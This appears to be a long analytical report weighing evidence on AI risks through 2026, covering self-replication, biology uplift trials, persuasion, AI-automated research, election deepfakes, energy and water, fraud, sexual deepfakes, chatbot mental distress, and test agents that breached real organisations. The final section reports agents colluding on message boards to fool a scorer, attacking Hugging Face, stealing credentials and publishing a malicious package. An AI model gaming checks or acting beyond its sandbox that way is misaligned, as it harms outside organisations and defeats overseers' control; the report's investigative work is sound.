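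In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether small models could spread to cheap household devices. If they could, switching off one data centre would not stop them. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got AI software running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

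They expect a self-copying model of this kind to spread slowly, with its numbers doubling over days. But if the number doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. Like the arithmetic for Drexler's assemblers, this calculation assumes that the copying succeeds.

The most important factor is how many new copies each copy makes, on average, before someone removes it. If the average is 0.9, a single original leads to about ten copies in total, including itself, before the chain dies out. If it is 1.1, the number of copies keeps growing until no vulnerable devices are left. The average depends on how quickly owners and manufacturers react, and neither experiment measured that.

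Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, so this is a developer's warning about its own technology, the sort of claim Lee Vinsel wants critics to check before repeating. For now, self-copying is a laboratory result obtained under simplified conditions.

### Helping a beginner produce a virus

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that existing studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative, and that the available literature did not suggest an immediate risk from the models of the time.

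In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well people or AI models solve problems that come up in complex virology experiments. Specialists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of individual specialists on questions in their own fields. Most forecasters had expected AI to match top specialists on the test only after 2030.

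That summer Hong and colleagues ran their randomised trial to test whether such knowledge helps beginners do the work. The participants came from the Boston area, and about four-fifths were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They received hourly pay, plus a bonus if they completed the study.

All 153 participants had four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned about half of them to a group with AI and the internet, and the rest to a group with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters turned off. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked AI tools, as well as email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask an expert for help.

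The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, starting with measuring small amounts of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a kind of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The last was measuring genetic material. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

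The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from. The researchers registered their main question in advance, which stopped them from choosing a more favourable one afterwards. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the study. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no final say over the design.

The trial found no significant uplift from AI, with 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completing all three core tasks. AI may still have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, but the trial compared several tasks, and one such result can arise by chance.

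When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even if it didn't help them finish.

#### How a high test score and a failed uplift can both be true

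The virology test and the trial measured different things. The test requires a written answer to a question that a specialist has already put into words, while a beginner in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and carry out the advice by hand. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument.

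With a score of 43.8%, o3 also answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A specialist can reject much of the bad advice, but a beginner may not recognise it. In the trial, the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Results on written tasks support this explanation. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners without it. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models alone, so some of the models' knowledge did not make it into the users' answers.

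Help with one part of a job can also have little visible effect when another part is the bottleneck. Suppose a beginner has a 40% chance of planning an experiment correctly and a 10% chance of carrying out a correct plan, which makes the overall chance of success 4%. If AI raises the first figure to 80% but doesn't change the second, the overall chance rises to 8%. In groups the size of those in the trial, about six people would succeed with AI and three without it, a difference that could easily be luck.

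The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many participants as the trial had.

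The result may also be out of date. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and most participants' help came from models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was released about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people may have got better at using them. Using AI more would not necessarily help, since participants who did so were no more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

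We can infer even less from the trial about people who already have laboratory skills. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a 2026 test in which trained biologists wrote plans for dangerous biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable. Anthropic ran this test itself, and it covered only written plans. But trained people need less help with the manual skills that AI failed to give beginners, so the same improvement on paper could matter more for them than for beginners.

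AI's ability to answer written virology questions at an expert level is a laboratory result. The claim that AI enables beginners to make a virus is still an argument from theory, because the effect did not appear in the only large trial that tested for it.

### Out-arguing skilled persuaders

Cory Doctorow's joke about a "mind-control ray" expresses a common doubt that machines can change people's minds. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in more detail in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that false stories were already plentiful, so more of them would not necessarily reach more readers, and that tailoring messages to individuals had shown only limited effects.

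AI systems can also persuade through conversation, where they can answer each objection as a person raises it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The researchers include staff of AISI and the University of Oxford, and their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

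Choosing such strong opponents makes the result harder to dismiss. An AI system that beats an average person may only be more fluent or better informed, but champion debaters are also fluent and well informed. The donations matter too. People may say in a survey that they have changed their minds just to be polite, so a donation, which costs them money, is stronger evidence.

The practical meaning of "three times as effective" depends on the starting point. If a canvasser persuades 2 people in 100, the AI persuades nearly 6. An AI campaign also has to get people to talk to it. If one person in a thousand agrees to a conversation and 6% of those change their minds, the campaign changes the minds of 6 people in every 100,000. Companies that already run popular chatbots would have far less trouble finding listeners.

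Persuading people to give to charity is not harmful, and a model could use the same skill to talk someone out of a false belief. An earlier experiment gives more reason for concern. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

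In controlled studies, AI has been more persuasive than skilled people. Simon, Altay and Mercier were mainly writing about the supply of false content to the public, so these studies don't contradict them. Whether persuasive AI can swing an election depends on its reach, competing messages and how long the effects last once people return to their usual news sources.

### Doing the research that improves AI

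In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that none of the conditions for such an "intelligence explosion" had appeared, and classed self-improving AI among the speculative risks that divert attention to science fiction.

His evidence runs to November 2025. He reported that self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two rounds, and that human researchers had come up with every major new design since 2023. He also argued that if AI were taking over its own development, each improvement should need less human effort and computing power. Instead, yearly spending on research and development had grown from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on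 the MMLU test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The MMLU figures are weak support because scores cannot exceed 100%. A model that improves from 60% to 76% makes 40% fewer errors. One that improves from 88% to 91.6% makes 30% fewer, though its gain in points is less than a quarter as large. Rising spending is also ambiguous. Companies may spend more because research has become less productive, or because each dollar now buys enough progress to justify a larger budget.

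A more basic problem is that El Louadi calculated the line in his main graph from the growth in computing power used for training, not from measured ability. He used a standard formula that links computing power to a model's errors. The line shows smooth progress with no sign of acceleration, but it would look the same if AI had begun to make researchers more productive.

The sixty years are also weaker evidence than he suggests. For most of that time no machine could do any AI research, so Good's idea could not be tested. The relevant record begins around 2025, when AI could contribute to the work.

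#### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

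The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and they had to step in on over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

If these figures are right, El Louadi's description of AI research as an entirely human activity was out of date within a year. His narrower claim, that no AI system has kept improving itself without people, still fits everything the companies reported.

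AI can write most of the code for a project without doing most of the research. Suppose coding takes up two weeks of a five-week project. If AI wrote all the code instantly, people would still need three weeks to choose questions, run experiments and interpret the results, so the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, because AI may write long routine sections while people write the short ones that matter most.

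Overall AI progress in 2026 shows no sign of a sustained doubling in pace. Epoch AI combines many test results into its Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which counts against El Louadi's description of progress as smooth. But that speed-up came well before AI was writing much of Anthropic's code. From September 2024 to September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI had estimated from data to the end of 2025.

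If AI assistance had doubled the rate of progress during 2026, the index should have been rising by nearly 30 points a year. Progress might have slowed without AI because the remaining problems are harder, and AI may have made up the difference. In that case, the index would look the same as if AI had had little effect.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops from AI to its own development are weak. In a weak loop, for example, a 10% improvement in AI might speed up research enough to bring a further 3% improvement, which brings another 0.9%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to a little over 14%. If each gain instead produced another of at least the same size, progress would have no such limit. Good's argument depends on this stronger kind of loop, but AI can be very useful to researchers even if the loop is weak.

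Anthropic and OpenAI took their own measurements, and all their figures are hard to check because outsiders cannot see the projects behind them. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading. Both companies also have a commercial reason to present their systems as capable.

The limited independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit OpenAI's account of a system that handles well-defined tasks while people choose the direction.

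AI's place on the readiness scale therefore depends on which part of research we mean. AI routinely writes code for AI research at Anthropic, and staff at both companies use it on longer tasks under supervision, though we know how well it does mostly from their own reports. A system that keeps producing better successors without human direction still exists only in theory.

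## Recorded harms from AI in everyday use

Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and police forces, regulators, charities, courts and newspapers record some of the harm that results. We can use these records to tell whether a feared harm has happened and roughly how large it is, provided we know how cases get into them.

### How incident databases fill up

The non-profit AI Incident Database accepts links to news reports from the public. Its editors decide whether each report describes harm or a near miss involving an AI system, and they file reports about the same event under a single incident number. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find news articles and group those about the same event.

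Neither collection can easily include a harm that no journalist has written about. Journalists look for a named victim, a striking video or a court filing. Someone who misses out on a job because software misread her CV usually never learns why, so she has nothing to tell a reporter. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, but years passed before the affair became national news. A simple count of incidents would give the affair the same weight as one fake photograph.

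Incident counts also lack a denominator, such as the number of users. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and harms 10 in every million, and newspapers report a tenth of the cases. That makes 100 victims and 10 reports. Reports could double the next year if the number of users, the rate of harm or the share of cases reported doubled.

| | Users | Harmed per million users | People harmed | Share that newspapers report | Reports |
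|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Press interest doubles | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Danger per user doubles | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

Reports of harm from a chatbot can double because twice as many people use it and twice as many are harmed, or because press interest doubles while the harm stays the same. In both cases, the risk to each user is unchanged. ChatGPT went from 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 800 million in October, so twice as many reports about it over those months would not show that it had become more dangerous.

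### Election deepfakes

Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes predictions from before and during those years, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world.

Simon and Altay had already called such fears overblown in a 2023 paper with Hugo Mercier. They argued that most false content goes to a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, who can already find as much as they want. They also cited an estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content before people read more false content than reliable content. For example, if 2% of what people read is false and AI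 doubles the appeal of only the false items, that share rises to only about 4%.

They relied mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies and acknowledged that the effects might be worse elsewhere. They also set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could befriend people and then mislead them.

After the 2024 elections, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 election deepfakes on a list compiled by the magazine WIRED. They reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used an AI copy of his own voice to read out typed messages. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for each of the other 39, someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

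The best-known case was a robocall in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden and told people not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, the magician who made the recording spent 20 minutes and $1 on it. An impersonator would also have been cheap for one recording, but the difference in cost would matter to someone who wanted hundreds. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that spreading false content is harder than producing it, and that AI doesn't make spreading it cheaper.

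They acknowledge that their list may be far from complete. The German Marshall Fund's similar list, which covers a longer period, has 133 entries. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a third count of 215 cases across 50 countries. All three counts depend on somebody noticing a fake, and people are least likely to notice the most convincing ones.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, reduced this problem by running detection software on images from 187,778 posts made on X, Bluesky and Reddit over six days around the April 2025 vote. The software flagged 5.9% of the images. In a check on images from the same platforms, it caught 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. At those error rates, about 6.6% of the images from the election posts would be fake, and about one in eight of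 the flagged images would be real.

About half of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. Politically harmful deepfakes received 0.1% of the views on X. However, the study left out video and audio, and realistic fabricated images, though rarer, got more views than most other political deepfakes.

During Ireland's 2025 presidential campaign, a realistic fake of an RTÉ news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win easily. In the Dutch election that year, researchers found relatively little AI content, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as ordinary political posts, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). That figure covers only the successful deepfakes, not the average one.

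American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in the previous election cycle. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle. For the 2026 midterms, the project found at least $187 million. It finds ads partly by following up press reports, so some of the increase may come from greater press interest, though hardly all of it. It also misses ads that nobody recognises as AI. In September, 69% of the ads it had found carried no notice that they used AI, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

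More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The headline of KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) is based on strategists' opinions, and the losses don't show that the ads had no effect, since a candidate who lost by four points might have lost by five without them. Research on ordinary campaigning gives stronger reason to doubt that the ads swayed voters. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

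#### Whether trust is wearing away

None of these counts would reveal a slow loss of trust. In *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election*, Bridgman, Phillips and colleagues agree that AI had little immediate effect on the vote, but they call this a warning stage that could become "catastrophic for public trust". They think manipulation and polarisation are steadily eroding democratic trust.

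Their own monitoring found that Canadians' trust in the electoral process remained relatively strong, and they blame influencers, weak moderation and Meta's ban on news as well as AI. To detect a decline in trust, researchers would have to ask the same questions over several elections and separate the effect of deepfakes from the effect of warnings about them. After the 2026 midterms, about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the result, far more than are likely to have been fooled by one.

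The record through 2026 supports the view that the fear of fake images and videos swinging national elections is overrated. The evidence is thinner for poorer countries, where CIVICUS (2025) found that crude fakes made without AI were still a more common threat. It also doesn't cover chatbots, which have persuaded people through conversation in experiments.

### Electricity and water

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was 17% more than in 2024 and roughly what Germany generates in a year. Centres that specialise in AI used 155 TWh, and centres that mainly run other services, such as email, video streaming and online banking, used the rest. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives these shares of total electricity.

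| Place | All data centres | AI-focused centres |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Europe | 1.6% | Not given |
| United States | 5% | About 2% |
| Ireland | More than 20% | Not given |
| Virginia | More than 25% | Not given |

Even the world total is uncertain. The Energy Institute, using data from S&P Global, reports 788 TWh for the same year. Its figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably explains half to two-thirds of the gap with the IEA's figure. The IEA measures electricity use more directly, while S&P estimates it from the capacity of installed equipment and assumptions about how heavily operators use that equipment.

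A person's own chatbot questions use little electricity, though many people worry about it. Google estimates that a typical text question to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in ten seconds. Epoch AI's independent estimate for ChatGPT is 0.3 watt-hours. Electricity use in the European Union, including industry, averages about 17,000 watt-hours per person per day, so asking 100 such questions in a day would add less than 0.2%.

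We can't work out AI's total electricity use from the small figures for simple questions. The IEA calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 3% of what AI-focused data centres already use. Training new models and other uses, such as generating video, must account for much of the rest. An AI agent reasoning through a long task can use around 50 watt-hours per request, more than 150 times as much as a simple question.

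The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task can fall by at least 90% a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, partly because people use AI more often and for heavier tasks. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. It projects that their emissions will double by 2035 but make up only about 2% of emissions from the electricity sector.

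#### A thousandfold mistake about water

The 2025 dispute over water concerned a figure in *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao. She wrote that a data centre Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population (Undark, 2025). Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, questioned the number. Hao (2025) then found that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. Because a cubic metre is 1,000 litres, the error made the residents' water use look a thousand times smaller than it was.

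With the unit corrected, the data centre could use roughly as much water as the residents. Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* gives a lower figure, 0.22 times the city's use and 3% of what the municipal system supplies. Part of the remaining difference may be because Hao described what the centre could require, while Masley reports what he says it actually uses.

In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Masley also puts the water use of data centres in the United States in 2023 at 200 to 250 million gallons a day, about 0.2% of the fresh water the country consumes. Most of that water supported the internet rather than AI.

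Even a small share of national water use can be too much for a town's pipes. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), Shaolei Ren, Adam Wierman and their colleagues point out that water companies, like electricity grids, have to meet demand on the hottest and driest days. Small and medium-sized systems make up nearly 99% of American community water systems, and many can't afford to expand. Three recent upgrades for large technology companies cost nearly $1 billion in total.

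*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) proposes an index to measure this local pressure. It multiplies a centre's average water use, as a share of the utility's capacity, by the fraction of that water that doesn't return to the system and by the ratio of peak to average use. If a centre takes 5% of capacity on an average day, 80% of the water evaporates, and use rises to six times the average in a heatwave, the index is 0.05 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.24. On the peak day, the centre would permanently remove water equal to almost a quarter of the system's capacity, even though its average use looks modest.

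The record supports calling two risks overrated: the electricity behind simple chatbot questions and data centres' share of national water use. It doesn't support calling the risk overrated in places such as Virginia and Ireland, or in towns with little spare water, so neither "overrated" nor "under-recognised" fits electricity and water use as a whole.

### Fraud

Reported losses from fraud in the United States rose in 2024. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion, 33% more than in 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission recorded $12.5 billion, 25% more. These totals overlap and omit losses that victims didn't report. They also cover all kinds of fraud, most of which people can commit without AI.

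The FTC received about 2.6 million fraud reports in both years, but the share of people who reported losing money rose from 27% to 38%. Total losses therefore rose because more people reported losing money, even though the average loss fell by about a tenth. More convincing scams, which AI can help write, would produce this pattern, but so would a change in which victims file reports.

In Britain, by contrast, cases in which criminals tricked people into sending them money fell by about 20% in 2024, and losses fell by 2% to £451 million, according to the trade body UK Finance. Criminals in both countries could use much the same AI tools, so banks' defences, the payment system and reporting habits must matter a great deal, whatever AI contributes.

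Famous cases can make one AI technique look more common than it is, while ordinary uses of AI go uncounted. In the most famous AI fraud, which was unusual, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call in which deepfakes imitated his colleagues. Victims and police could see what AI had done. If a criminal asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a scam message, the message looks like any other and nobody records the use of AI.

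Fraud is clearly a large harm, but these figures can't show how much smaller it would be without AI, so they don't support calling AI's part in it either overrated or under-recognised.

### Sexual imagery

AI's part in sexual deepfakes is much easier to establish, because AI makes the image itself. Counting them is still difficult. American internet companies must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

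The fifteenfold increase in reports in a single year came mostly from Amazon searching its own data, rather than from criminals making more images with AI. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in material it had gathered to train AI.

Staff at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examine suspected abuse material themselves. They confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Closer searching may explain some of this 260-fold rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because video generators became much better and easier to get in the same year.

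Sexualised AI images harm adults as well as children. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate depends on the group's definition of sexualised, which included people in swimwear. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026.

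Surveys can reach victims who never go to the police. In February 2026 the UN children's agency UNICEF reported research in 11 countries suggesting that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. Some children won't know that such images of them exist, and others may be wrong about how the images were made. The figure is still far higher than any in an incident database, as we would expect when embarrassment keeps victims from reporting.

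Simon, Altay and Mercier warned in 2023 that alarm about misinformation could overshadow non-consensual pornography. The record since then is good reason to call sexual deepfakes under-recognised, at least compared with election deepfakes. Both use the same technology, but sexual deepfakes harm the people they depict even when nobody is fooled. Yet in the 27-country news count, the category that covers such images appeared in only 8.3% of the articles about AI's harms.

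### Chatbots and mental distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they depend on software detecting rare and ambiguous conversations.

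The totals are alarming, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at night. In a 2023 American government survey, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had a plan for six weeks of the year, about 0.16% of adults would have one in any given week, close to OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. We don't know the real number of weeks, and OpenAI's users live all over the world. The calculation shows only that a figure like OpenAI's could arise even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, or if it helped some people and harmed others.

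Court cases contain far more detail about individuals. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died in Florida. A trial might establish what happened to one person, but lawsuits can't be used to calculate how often chatbots cause harm, because conversations that helped don't lead to lawsuits.

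Clinical evidence is only beginning to appear. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose use of chatbots might have harmed them, for example by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher, since the search could find only cases where staff had mentioned a chatbot. It could also be lower, because people becoming psychotic may build delusions around whatever is at hand, as earlier patients did with radio and television.

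To separate these possibilities, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who don't use the chatbot. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people in 2025, but it compared kinds of chatbot use and had no group without a chatbot. The people who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to it more.

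A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot designed by researchers at Dartmouth College, compared people who used it with people on a waiting list. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder, and those who used Therabot improved more. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, so the result may not apply to a teenager using a general chatbot alone. For general chatbots, the record justifies concern about vulnerable users, but it doesn't show whether the risk is overrated or under-recognised, because the number of people they harm or help is still unknown.

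## AI agents that acted without permission in 2026

Until 2026, an AI system breaking out of a test and attacking outside computers was a standard example of science fiction. By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked real organisations without permission. Some people think this is an early, weak form of the behaviour that was feared. Others see failures of oversight and engineering, in tests where agents were asked to hack and used ordinary techniques. To choose between these readings, we need to know what the agents were told and what they did.

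### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said its own models were responsible for the intrusion.

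OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

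The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They could read the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works. When they report that agents "knew" something, they mean that the agents wrote it in those notes.

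Some of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they began leaving messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected.

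That search led agents to attack Hugging Face for information about how the scorer worked. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began.

OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing system, and took passwords and other credentials. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

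Most of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. We therefore don't know how much further the attack would have gone.

#### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Agents in training had been leaving each other notes on the same kind of server since May, and late that month an internal team noticed one of them doing so. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but advised that there was no need to stop it.

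A week later, the agents overloaded the server and it failed. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The new message board appeared the following day. The leaders handling incidents had not realised that agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

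Activity inside OpenAI's own network on 19 July finally raised the alarm. In one run that day, agents based on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software server.

### Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had been told to find a hidden flag in a simulated network with no internet access. The models actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests.

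In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

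In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get into more of the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

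In the last run, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published its account.

### AISI's 122 runs

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

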